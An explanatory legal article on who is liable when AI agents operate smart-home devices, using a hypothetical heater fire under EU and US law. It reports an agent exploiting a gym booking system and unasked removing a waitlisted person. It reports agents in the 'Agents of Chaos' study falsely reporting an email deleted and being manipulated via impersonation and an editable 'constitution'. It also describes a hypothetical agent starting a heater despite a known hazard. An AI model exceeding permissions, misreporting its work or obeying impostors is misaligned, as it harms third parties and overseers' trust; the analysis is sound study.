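# Who is liable when a general AI agent operates another company's physical device

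## The companies involved and how a command reaches the device

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by acting through other software or devices, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Agents that run on general-purpose models can now switch on heaters, start vacuum cleaners and set thermostats, and the makers of those appliances often had no part in building the agent. If such an action injures someone or burns a home, the victim has several companies to consider suing.

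The developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model. The deployer puts the agent into use, by selling it under its own name or running it in its own business. The device maker builds the appliance. A platform, which is a service such as Google Home, usually passes commands from the agent to the appliance. One company can hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, sells an assistant, runs a platform and makes thermostats. The user, who made the request and lives with the appliance, may also bear part of the loss.

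In the European Union, the main law is Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products ("the Directive"), which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Under either system, a lawyer first has to know what each company contributed to the command.

### From the request to the heating element

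When a user asks an agent to have the flat warm by six, the request first reaches the deployer's software, which engineers call the host. According to a guide from AI Engineer, the host coordinates the conversation, access to the model, permissions and the user's consent. The host passes the request to the model with a list of tools. Each tool is a named operation, such as "switch on a device", with a description and the arguments it accepts.

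The model then picks a tool and proposes an operation with its arguments, such as which heater to turn on and at what power. Ordinary program code, not the model, carries out the call and returns the result. Before the call runs, the deployer's code can refuse it, ask the user, or add its own limit.

The host program and the model often come from different companies. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, retells an Australian case reported by the broadcaster ABC. A man asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to book him a place in a gym class. His copy ran on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the system normally allowed, and, without being asked, removed another person from a waitlist. Anthropic trained the model, and other people wrote the program that let it act. The same split matters when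 an agent controls a heater, although this case involved no physical device. When users install open-source software themselves, there may be no company in the deployer's position.

An agent needs a shared protocol to use services outside its host. This is now usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), before MCP a model without tools would suggest steps that the user had to carry out by hand. A company that wants agents to use its service now runs an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy between an outside service and an AI application. The server publishes its tools, and any host with a compatible client can call them once it has access. A platform can therefore write one server for every agent, and a deployer can support every such platform, even if the two companies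 have never had any contact.

The Model Context Protocol leaves most safety decisions to the host. Under its rules for tools, a model can discover and call tools automatically. There "should" always be a human able to deny a call, and hosts "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and keep a log. Servers, however, "must" validate what they receive, control access and limit the rate of calls. In technical standards, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation that a programmer can set aside for good reason. An agent that starts a heater without asking anyone may therefore still conform to the protocol.

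Servers can also attach risk labels to their tools. A March post on the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), lists four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. None of them covers heat, moving parts or whether anyone is at home. A tool without labels is treated as one that makes changes and may destroy things, but the labels are only hints, and nothing enforces them. The post also reports that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which means confining a program so that its mistakes cannot spread. Sandboxing may be sensible for software that edits files, but it does very little for a heater, because a heater's purpose is to act on the room outside the computer.

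The same post points out that a tool's risk of enabling data theft depends on what else is in the session, and the same is true of the risk from appliances. Starting a heater is usually harmless, but not when another tool has just reported that something is leaning against it. Only the host has the command, that report and the user's request together. Model Context Protocol (2025) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the context it needs. Since the July version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), every request is also sent on its own and includes the name and version of the client software. A platform can therefore identify the program that sent the command "heater on", but not the reason it was sent.

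The command then goes from the platform to the appliance. Google's developer documentation uses "device traits" to define what a type of device can do, and "fulfillment" to mean the service that handles a request and carries out the action. For many products, that service runs on the device maker's servers, which send the command to the appliance over the internet. Products that use Matter, an industry standard for connecting home devices, can take commands over the home network. The final stage is the heater's own controls (the thermostat, any timer, and the cut-out that stops the current when the casing overheats), which work the same way whoever sent the command.

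| Link | Who builds it | Who can change it after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | The developer, by retraining it; the deployer, by switching to another model |
| Host: instructions, permissions, confirmations | Deployer | The deployer, by a software update; the user, through the settings |
| MCP server and its list of permitted commands | Platform, or a device maker that runs its own server | Whoever runs the server, for all connected agents at once |
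| Device maker's online service | Device maker | The device maker, which can refuse or limit remote commands |
| Software inside the appliance | Device maker | The device maker, if the appliance accepts updates |
| Heating element, casing, thermal cut-out | Device maker | Hardly anyone, short of a recall or repair |
| The room around the appliance | User | The user |

### Google Home opens to outside agents

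For years, Google set fairly strict terms for other companies' software to access a Google Home. Under Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, the person who manages the home can grant or revoke an app's access by type of device, and an app must be certified before it can request access to locks. According to an older Google post, developers who used its Home APIs, the programming interfaces for controlling a home, also had to pass certification before launching an app.

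In September 2026 Google added Home MCP, a route for agents. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, dates the start of early access to 16 September, but Bonk (2026), in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*, wrote that day that subscribers would get it "in the coming weeks". Any agent that supports the protocol can connect. Google names its own Antigravity and three outside agents, Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw. Early access is available only in the United States, in English, to subscribers to the $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan, so for now an agent could not cause a heater fire in Europe by this route.

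According to Constantin, a connected agent can reach every device in the home, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to Matter light bulbs, along with the event history. Early testers had agents summarise footage across several cameras and report what the children did when they got home. Ben (2026), in *Claude darf jetzt das Licht schalten*, adds that an agent can list the rooms, query the current state of each device and carry out supported commands. The heater fire described below is realistic because the same agent can summarise camera footage and operate switches.

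The user sets up the connection. Constantin describes creating a Google Cloud project, configuring a consent screen and copying over a client ID and a secret code, but no step in which Google certifies the agent. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, but the prompt it supplied for this still pointed to a test address, a sign that the product is at an early stage.

Google blocks safety-critical commands, such as unlocking a door, an example both Ben and Constantin give. It also limits how many commands an agent can send in a given period. These measures might not stop an agent from turning on a heater dangerously, because one command is enough to start a fire and neither account mentions a block on heating appliances. The ban on unlocking doors shows that the platform can refuse a whole class of commands from any agent, and a claimant's lawyer would surely ask why Google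 did not block heater commands too.

Google also warns in its developer documentation, as quoted by Constantin, that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Ben reports that Google advises users who share a home to tell the rest of the household that an outside agent can reach its devices and data, but this advice doesn't cover neighbours, who can also lose their home in a fire.

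### Three kinds of connection

How the agent was connected to the device affects what its maker is responsible for. Under the Directive, for example, part of a maker's responsibility depends on whether it authorised or consented to the connection.

Sometimes the device maker itself gives the agent access. Gangwar (2026), in *Nanoleaf will soon let you control your smart lights*, reports that Nanoleaf, a Toronto company that makes smart lights, launched its own MCP server on 30 September 2026 so that people could control its products through ChatGPT and Claude. It promised one-click integrations for October. A user can ask for a room that feels like sunset, and the model chooses the colours. Nanoleaf knows that general-purpose models will choose the settings and sells its lights partly on that basis, so it would have a hard time arguing that it did not expect the resulting commands.

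More often the connection is possible because the device supports an open standard or belongs to a platform that somebody later opened. The maker allowed outside control in general, with no particular agent in mind. Google's *Gemini for Home*, an announcement to device makers, counted more than 800 million devices that they had connected to its platform and said its Gemini model would bring conversational control to all of them with no additional work by the makers. A company that had joined so people could say "heater on" thus found a language model interpreting vaguer requests, and in September 2026 other companies' agents could follow.

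An agent can reach a device without a large platform. Bhutani (2026), in *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, linked Claude to Home Assistant, a program people use to run their smart homes from their own computer. He created an access token, pasted it into a settings file, and found that Claude could switch devices on and off and adjust the climate settings. Small outside projects also connect agents to devices. Groupthink-dev's *google-home-blade-mcp* (2026) connected them to Nest thermostats through Google's official device interface in April, five months before Home MCP. In a poll attached to Bhutani's article, 30 per cent of 396 readers said they would give an AI full access to their smart home, and 35 per cent would allow read-only access with guardrails. These readers are gadget enthusiasts, so the public may well be warier.

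An agent can also connect to a device without the maker's permission. Someone may work out the private signals between an appliance and its phone app, then write software that imitates the app. Or a user may hand over a password so that the agent can operate the maker's app as a person would. The user has agreed to this, but the maker has not and may never find out. A maker that does find out can try to stop such access, as the Chamberlain Group did in 2023 when it blocked unauthorised apps from the service behind its garage-door openers. If it notices and does nothing, it can no longer claim that it could not have expected such use.

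### The heater fire

The following case is hypothetical, and its facts and amounts are fixed. The amounts are given without a currency so that they can be used on both sides of the Atlantic.

A user asks an agent to have the flat warm by six and goes out. The deployer sells the agent to consumers under its own name, but the agent runs on a separate developer's model. The heater's maker enrolled the heater with a platform that later opened to outside agents. The connection is therefore an open-standard one, since the maker neither invited nor blocked this agent. The user has given the agent access to the heater and a camera.

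At two o'clock the agent starts the heater at full power. It has already read a summary of the camera's footage that mentioned a drying rack against the heater. The platform relays the command correctly. The heater's manual forbids covering the heater or leaving it unattended, yet the heater accepts remote starts with no time limit. The laundry catches fire and the fire spreads. The user loses 60,000 and a neighbour loses 140,000, a total of 200,000.

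No part of the system broke, and the platform delivered exactly the command it received. The manual is hard to reconcile with the product, because someone who starts a heater remotely is probably not in the room. The agent had the one piece of information that should have stopped it, and it had four hours to ask.

### Negligence, defects, causation and shared liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the other side owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the damage. Any of the parties could be negligent, including the user who put a drying rack against a heater. The user can sue for the 60,000 and be sued by the neighbour at the same time.

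How much care is reasonable? The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*: a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or

B < P × L.

Courts seldom do this calculation literally, but it shows what the parties would dispute. Suppose that one in 1,000 starts with laundry against the heater leads to a fire like this one. The expected loss is then 200,000 / 1,000 = 200 per such start, while a message asking the user to check takes a few seconds. The deployer could answer that it would have to send the message before every start, including the harmless ones. If laundry is in the way on only one start in 1,000, the expected loss across all starts falls to 0.20 each, and it is less clear that constant interruptions are justified. But the agent had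 read about the rack, so it could have asked this time without asking before every start. The figure to compare with the burden is therefore much closer to 200.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if nobody can prove that the maker was careless. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. American courts disagree on when software counts as a product, whereas the Directive expressly includes it.

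American lawyers sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a badly soldered thermostat in one heater of a batch. Nothing in the heater fire suggests a manufacturing defect. A design defect affects every unit because the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. The unlimited remote start could be a design defect, and so could a design that lets the agent read about a hazard and act anyway. A warning defect, the basis of a claim for failure to warn, exists when the maker did not adequately explain the product's risks or safe use. The heater's manual contained the right warnings, but they were in a booklet, and the agent was operating the heater. Instead of these three categories, the Directive uses one general test, which is whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

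A claimant must show that the fault or defect caused the loss. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. The fire would not have happened that afternoon without the agent's command or without the drying rack, so both are causes in this sense. It is harder to show that the missing time limit was a cause. If the laundry caught fire at ten past two, a one-hour limit would have made no difference, and the neighbour could not recover on that ground however bad the design was. Courts then ask whether the harm was close enough to the risk that made the conduct wrongful, which rules out freak consequences but clearly not a fire from a covered heater. The platform's relay was also a cause in the first sense, but the platform is liable only if someone shows that it was careless or that its service was defective.

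Suppose a court holds the deployer and the heater maker equally responsible for the neighbour's loss of 140,000. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can collect the whole amount from either. The one that pays then has recourse, which means it can recover 70,000 from the other, but if the other is bankrupt, it bears the full amount. The Directive uses joint and several liability. Many American states have restricted it, and where each party owes only its own share, the neighbour can collect only 70,000 if the deployer is bankrupt.

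## Finding out what went wrong and proving it

After the heater fire, the neighbour has little evidence beyond a fire report. The records that would show why the heater started are on servers belonging to the deployer, the developer, the platform and the heater maker, and the neighbour may sue any of them. Companies routinely delete old logs, so some of this evidence may be gone within weeks.

### Collecting the evidence

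The heater is the first piece of evidence to preserve. Nobody should move it, take it apart or reconnect it to the internet until experts for every likely defendant have had a chance to inspect it. If it is reconnected, an update could overwrite its memory.

A Connecticut case about a house fire shows how an investigation can go wrong. Justice Zarella (2011) recounts in *Metropolitan Property and Casualty Insurance Company v. Deere and Company et al* that an insurer's investigator sifted through almost an entire garage bay, threw whatever he thought irrelevant into the backyard, and concluded that the fire had started at a lawn tractor. The debris lay there unsecured for about two weeks before the manufacturer's expert arrived. The expert concluded that the fire had started at a workbench, and the manufacturer accused the investigator of spoiling the evidence.

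While the heater is being secured, the neighbour's lawyer should write to all four companies and ask them to keep their records. The lawyer should also request the exact versions of the model, the deployer's instructions and the heater's software, because the next update could change any of them. The lawyer can then collect the records, starting with the user's request and following the command to the heater.

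| Record | Who usually has it | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and earlier conversation | Deployer; often the user, in the app | What the user asked for, and any limits the user set | What the user meant by a vague request |
| The agent's steps | Deployer; sometimes the developer | What information reached the model, what it proposed, and whether anyone confirmed it | Why the model chose that action |
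| Permissions | Deployer and platform | What the agent could do at the time, and which account allowed it | Whether the user understood what they were allowing |
| Platform log | Platform | Which program sent which command, and when | The request behind the command |
| Device log | Device maker, or the appliance's own memory | Which command arrived, what the heater did, and when it lost contact | What was lying against the heater |

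A settings page shows the agent's current permissions, which the user may have changed since the fire. The clocks on the different systems may also be a few minutes apart, which could matter a lot if the dispute is about whether a warning arrived before the command.

An empty log doesn't prove that nothing happened. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge Porter (2026) describes a Ford Explorer that had deployed its airbags and hit a hillside. Its control module should have recorded both events but recorded neither, and nobody could explain why.

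### Sorting the possible failures

The investigator can find most failures by comparing each record with the next one in the chain. If the agent's steps were aimed at a different goal from the one in the prompt, the agent misread the request. For example, it might have taken "by six" to mean six the next morning. If the goal is right but the agent chose a dangerous way to reach it, the plan was unsafe.

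The permissions can also show that an agent had more access than it needed. A user might connect an agent so that it can report the temperature, then find that it can also switch on the heater. It then matters whether the user chose that access or the deployer offered no narrower option.

A relay error shows up as a difference between the command the host sent and the one the heater received, such as 20 minutes becoming 20 hours. If all the records agree but the heater did something its own controls should have blocked, those controls failed. One accident can easily involve several of these failures.

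Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a legal paper from Stanford, proposes four questions that a court could answer from the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful action?
3. Was the action within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as doing something irreversible or affecting third parties, without asking for confirmation?

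In the heater fire, the answer to the first three questions is yes. The answer to the fourth is probably yes too, since a heater running against laundry can burn down a neighbour's home. Yao would treat starting the heater as a means the agent chose to reach a goal the user had authorised, which points towards the developer or deployer rather than the user. The questions are useful but cover only the agent, so a court that relied on them alone would miss a relay error or a heater with no time limit. Yao hasn't yet tested the scheme against court decisions.

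### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

An agent's explanation of why it did something is poor evidence of the cause, though people often rely on it. The explanation is new text that the model generates from whatever is in the conversation at that point, rather than a readout of the process that produced the command. Reasoning that the host recorded before the command is better evidence, because there was no accident to explain yet. But the model generated that text too, and it can leave out things that affected the choice.

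Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents' reports can be plainly false. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, the program from the gym-booking case, two using Claude Opus 4.6 and four using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The agents had email, chat channels, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access on their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

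One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret, and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local email setup instead, and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the email still in the online mailbox. The next day Ash posted an account that presented the episode as confirmation that it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures", although it had broken its owner's email at the request of someone with no authority over it. A record of the commands would have shown a local reset and no deletion on the mail server.

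The experiments also show how hard it can be to trace an action to a person. A researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash detected the change because it could see that the account number was still the researcher's. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name, and the researcher got it to delete the files containing its memory, its tool settings and its records of dealings with people. A log with only display names would have attributed the researcher's instructions to the owner, and the deletion destroyed part of the evidence. An investigator should therefore look for account numbers, and for logs stored where the agent can't change them.

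In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and used it to make Ash remove people from a chat server and try to shut down other agents. Ash's memory contained the link but not the editor's name, so an investigator would also need the document's edit history.

Other faults came from the model's provider. When an agent running on Kimi dealt with politically sensitive subjects, the provider's service cut off its answers with an "unknown error". If a similar error interrupted an agent halfway through a heating task, the deployer's log might record only that the task had failed.

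Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault for the lost email setup. They list the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw and the model provider. Their agents controlled no appliances and had unusually few restrictions. The researchers looked for single failures and didn't measure how often they happen. The agents also resisted several other attacks. But one false report is enough to show why a court should check an agent's account against the system's records.

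### Disclosure and presumptions under the Directive

In many EU countries, claimants have had little power to obtain a company's internal records. *Product Liability Directive*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, contrasts those countries with Ireland, where courts have long ordered extensive disclosure. Article 9 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends disclosure to product claims in every member state. Once a claimant has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal.

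The court has to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order a company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which will help when the evidence is thousands of log lines. Defendants can ask for evidence too, so if the user sues, the deployer could request the chat history on the user's phone.

The Directive doesn't define "plausible", and it is too new for courts to have settled the meaning. Competition law offers a rough analogy. Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases* reports a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on a restriction between companies at different levels of a supply chain. The court held that proving a company had broken the law did not by itself make a damages claim plausible. The claimant also had to offer reasonably available evidence of harm and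 causation. If courts take the same approach to products, the neighbour should bring the fire report and some evidence that an agent was controlling the heater.

The recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, leave evidence held by third parties to national law, according to the version published by the Council of the European Union. With five parties involved, a neighbour who sues only the heater maker can't use Article 9 to get the deployer's log, which is a good reason to sue the deployer as well.

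Article 10 lightens the claimant's burden of proof with presumptions, which are conclusions that the court must draw unless the defendant disproves them. Under Article 10(2), the court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

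The Council of the European Union gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A malfunction is much less obvious when a heater switches on after receiving a command to do so.

Under Article 10(3), if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Suppose the neighbour proves that the heater was defective because it had no one-hour limit, but nobody knows when the laundry caught fire. Without the presumption, the neighbour would have to show that the fire started after three o'clock. If the court accepts that fire is a typical result of this defect, the maker has to show that the fire started before then. Article 10(5) allows the defendant to rebut any of these presumptions, and a device log that ends abruptly at ten past two might be enough.

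Some cases will remain unclear even after disclosure. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult for the claimant, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant must also show that whatever the court is to presume is likely. According to the Council of the European Union, a claimant in an AI case has to argue that proof is too difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the system works.

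Freshfields' *Product risks today*, a law firm commentary, warns that courts may use this provision to skip taking evidence. The text gives companies some protection, since disclosure comes first and the claimant must still show likelihood. But the worry is reasonable, because the provision would give judges an easy way to avoid weeks of expert argument about a language model.

### Discovery, lost records and the malfunction doctrine in America

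American claimants already have broad access to evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence, each side can demand documents, inspect objects and question witnesses under oath. They can also subpoena companies outside the lawsuit, so the neighbour could get the platform's log without suing the platform.

Federal courts can punish a party for losing electronic records only under Rule 37(e). The District of Arizona's *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022) sets out three conditions: the party had a duty to keep the record because a lawsuit had begun or the party expected one, it lost the record by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and no other source can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order the measures needed to cure that harm. Harsher measures, such as telling the jury to assume the record was unfavourable, require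 proof that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Before this rule took effect in 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed such an instruction for negligence alone. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a law journal article, points out that the rule left the law on physical evidence unchanged. So in some courts, carelessly throwing away the heater could have worse consequences than carelessly deleting the log. State courts have their own rules.

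If the product is gone, a claimant may be able to use the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer a defect from the accident. In Zarella's version, the claimant must show that such an accident doesn't ordinarily happen without a defect. The claimant must also show that the defect most likely existed when the product left the maker or seller, and didn't come from another reasonably possible cause, such as bad maintenance. The claimant doesn't have to rule out every remote possibility.

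The insurer in the Connecticut case lost because it had too little evidence that the tractor was defective when it was sold. The tractor was five years old and had run badly since a tune-up. Only about 30 per cent of its electrical system survived, and experts for both sides found no defect in that part. The court accepted that a jury could trace the fire to an electrical failure in the tractor, but it still reversed a judgment of $749,642.69. By contrast, JD Supra's *Arkansas Federal Court Fans the Product* reports a 2020 ruling that let an insurer pursue a claim over a bathroom fan that had been destroyed in a fire.

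Courts disagree about whether the doctrine applies when the product survives. The driver in the airbag case argued that the missing crash data was equivalent to a destroyed product. Porter rejected this because the car and the module were still available and her side had never run the further tests her expert recommended. He added that her claim would have failed anyway because the car was 14 years old and had had three owners and several repairs. By contrast, White and Williams' *Examination of the Product Does Not Stop a Pennsylvania Court* describes a fire case in which the court applied the doctrine even though the plaintiffs' investigator had examined the product.

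A deployer whose log is missing could cite the airbag ruling and argue that anyone can still test its agent. The neighbour's best answer would be that the deployer has since changed the model or the instructions, so the version that started the heater no longer exists. Even then, the doctrine wouldn't help much with this fire, because laundry against a heater is an obvious alternative explanation. The neighbour doesn't need the doctrine to attack the heater's design, because they can test whether another heater of the same model, running the same software, accepts a remote start with no time limit.

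### The heater fire with complete logs

If all the logs are intact, the neighbour can show that the model received the camera summary mentioning the drying rack before it proposed the command, that nobody confirmed the command, and that the platform passed it on unchanged.

These records rule out a relay error and make a misread request unlikely. The remaining explanations are an unsafe plan and a heater that arguably should have refused to start without a limit. The agent's permissions are harder to criticise, since it needed the heater to do its job and the camera could have helped it do so safely.

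For this part of the claim, it is enough for the neighbour to prove that the warning was in the model's input before the command and that the deployer's software let the command through. The neighbour doesn't have to prove why the model did not account for the rack. If the agent's later output claims it had no information about the rack, the log disproves that.

Even a complete log may not separate the developer's contribution from the deployer's, but experts could investigate this by running the same situation many times with different instructions. Suppose the agent starts the heater in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 after the deployer adds an instruction to check for obstructions. This would suggest that the deployer had a simple fix available, although the developer would still have to answer for a model that often started the heater without that instruction.

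### The heater fire with the deployer's log deleted

If the deployer's log is gone, the platform's log still shows that the deployer's software started the heater at two o'clock. The platform may also have a copy of the camera summary, if it supplied one. The developer may have kept the text that the host sent to the model. The neighbour could rebuild much of the sequence from these records, but might not be able to show whether the agent asked the user for confirmation.

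In Europe, the neighbour would ask the court to presume a defect because the deployer failed to disclose the log. The deployer would reply that Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and that it can't disclose something it no longer has. The text doesn't settle this. The neighbour's argument is much stronger if the deployer deleted the log after hearing of the claim, since otherwise a company could escape the presumption by destroying the evidence. The neighbour could also seek a presumption under Article 10(4) by using the surviving records to show that a defect was likely. The deployer would then have to rebut that presumption without its own log, which might have been its best evidence.

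In an American federal court, the outcome would depend on when and why the deployer deleted the log. If an automatic process erased it before the deployer had any reason to expect a lawsuit, the court would probably impose no penalty. If the deployer carelessly let the process run after receiving the neighbour's letter, the court could let the neighbour tell the jury about the missing log. If the deployer deleted the log to hide what had happened, the court could tell the jury to assume that the log was unfavourable to the deployer, or even enter judgment against the deployer. Yao would go further and let gaps in the record count against whichever company controlled the logging.

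## Who counts as a manufacturer under the revised EU directive

The disclosure rules and presumptions in Articles 9 and 10 help the neighbour only against a company that the Directive makes liable. Under Article 8, that mainly means the manufacturer of a defective product or of a defective component. The neighbour therefore has to show first that each company in the chain supplied a product, and then that it fits one of these roles.

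### Why a heater command differs from printed advice

Article 4 defines a product as any movable item and expressly includes electricity and software. Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software and covers software whether it runs on a device or customers use it through the cloud. An agent that runs entirely on its deployer's servers is therefore a product. Information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or to source code alone.

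The deployer could try to use this exception by arguing that a language model produces text, so a bad command is just bad information, like a mistake in a cookbook.

The leading case on inaccurate information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *VI v KRONE* (2021). According to *Advocate General at the ECJ*, a summary by the law firm reuschlaw, an Austrian newspaper's column on herbal remedies recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but gave the time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the instructions had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher under the 1985 directive, which the new one replaces.

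She lost for two reasons, set out in 2TG's barristers' case note *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021). Health advice is a service, and the 1985 directive covered only products. The advice also could not make the newspaper itself defective, because a defect has to lie in the product's inherent characteristics. The Court described the advice as "unrelated to the printed newspaper", according to the journal article *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*.

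The deployer would quote another part of the ruling, reported by Courthouse News, which excludes advice that "concerns the use of another physical item", since a heater is also a physical item. But the reader in *KRONE* believed the column and put the horseradish on her own skin. The deployer's software carried out the command to the heater without anyone reading it and deciding to follow it, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

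The argument about inherent characteristics also works against the deployer. Correcting the number of minutes would not have changed the newspaper as a physical object. But an agent's tendency to start heaters that stand against laundry comes from how the developer trained the model and how the deployer set it up, so it is a characteristic of the software itself.

The rules on digital manufacturing files support this reading. Ordinary digital files are not products, but under recital 16 a file that lets a machine make something automatically is one. An e-book and a 3D-printing file could contain the same wrong measurements for a shelf bracket, but only the printing file would be a product. Like a printing file, a heater command controls a machine without a person reading it first, though it isn't a manufacturing file because it doesn't make anything.

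Liability is less clear if the agent only tells the user to put the heater on full power, and the user does so. The message resembles the advice in *KRONE*, but the software's own characteristics produced it. No court has yet decided this question under the Directive.

### The seller of the agent and the developer of its model

The deployer in the heater fire is the easiest company to classify. Article 4(10) of the directive treats as a manufacturer anyone who develops a product, has somebody else design or make it, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The deployer sells the agent to consumers under its own name, so it would be a manufacturer even if contractors had written all the code. Its liability also covers damage caused by a defective component that it built in, so it can't defeat the neighbour's claim by blaming the model.

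The model is such a component, because the definition covers any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone has integrated into a product or connected with it. Under Article 8(1)(b), the developer is liable alongside the deployer if three things are true:

- the model was defective;
- the deployer, as maker of the agent, built it in or agreed to its use; and
- the defect in the model made the agent defective.

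The deployer chose the model, so the developer can realistically dispute only the other two. Article 11 also gives the developer a defence if the agent's defect is attributable to its design. If tests showed that an instruction to check for obstructions prevented most of the dangerous starts, the developer would argue that leaving it out was a flaw in the deployer's design. The neighbour would reply that the model is also defective if it needs to be reminded not to heat laundry.

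A model seems to count as a product under the directive. Recital 13 covers any developer or producer of software, and companies that sell access to a model over the internet are selling software as a service. A developer might argue otherwise, since the recital refers to providers of "AI systems", and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, distinguishes a general-purpose model from a system built on it. That argument would do little to help the developer in the heater fire, because a component doesn't have to be a complete AI system.

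### The platform as a related service

The platform most likely provides a "related service", which Article 4 defines as a digital service without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions. The examples in recital 17 include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge and a voice assistant that controls products. Internet access is not a related service.

The definition requires the loss of only one function, and a heater loses remote starting when the platform is down, even though it still heats if someone presses the button. The platform would have a better argument if the maker's own app could also start the heater, because the owner would then lose only one of two ways to start it remotely.

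A related service is a type of component, so its provider can be liable under Article 8(1)(b) in the same way as the developer. If the platform had altered the command, the neighbour could sue the platform for the defective service and also the heater's maker, which had agreed to the connection when it enrolled the heater. The neighbour might also argue that the platform's software is itself a product, and would then not need to prove that any device maker had agreed to the connection. The directive leaves some tension on this point because it excludes "services as such" but includes software that customers use as a service.

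In the heater fire, where the relay worked correctly, the neighbour would have to show that a safe service would have blocked the command.

The Directive also has rules for "online platforms" where consumers buy from traders. These rules would matter for the website that sold the heater, but not for the service that switched it on.

### When the heater's maker must answer for the agent

The heater's maker is responsible for defects in the heater no matter who or what sends the commands. If a court decides that the heater needed a time limit, the maker can't avoid liability by blaming the agent. The consent test determines whether the maker must also pay for defects in the agent, which it neither built nor sold.

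Suppose the heater had a one-hour limit and every other protection a court could expect, and only the agent was defective. The agent would still count as a component of the heater, simply because the two are connected. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, treated an item as a component only if the product's maker connected it or the connection was within that maker's control. The final definition drops this condition. Control now appears in Article 8, where it decides whether the maker is liable for the component.

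Under Article 4(5), a connection is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer makes it, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. Recital 17 can give the impression that device makers answer for every assistant that controls their products, because it mentions voice assistants by name. But it treats such a service as part of the product only where the service is within the maker's control, and recital 18 lists three things that are not enough for consent:

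- making a connection technically possible;
- recommending certain brands; and
- not prohibiting a service or component.

A maker consents if it presents another company's service as part of its product. In the example in recital 50, a seller presents a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's maker.

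A maker that runs its own server for agents, as Nanoleaf does for its lights, has almost certainly consented. It could still dispute a claim involving an agent it never advertised, since agreeing to ChatGPT and Claude doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to every agent that uses the same server.

The heater fire is harder because it involves two connections. The maker agreed to connect the heater to the platform, but the platform later opened itself to outside agents. The neighbour would argue that by connecting the heater, the maker let the platform decide whose commands to pass on. The maker would answer that it agreed to the platform, and perhaps to the platform's own voice assistant, but merely failed to prohibit outside agents.

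The maker has the better argument because recital 18 fits its position almost exactly, but the enrolment contract could change this. If the maker accepted terms that allowed the platform to add other companies' agents, the neighbour could argue that the maker authorised those agents in advance. The neighbour should ask for the contract early, along with any advertising or packaging that mentions AI agents.

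A manufacturer also has control under the second part of Article 4(5) if it can supply software updates. Many connected heaters accept updates, so the neighbour could argue that everything connected to such a heater is within its maker's control.

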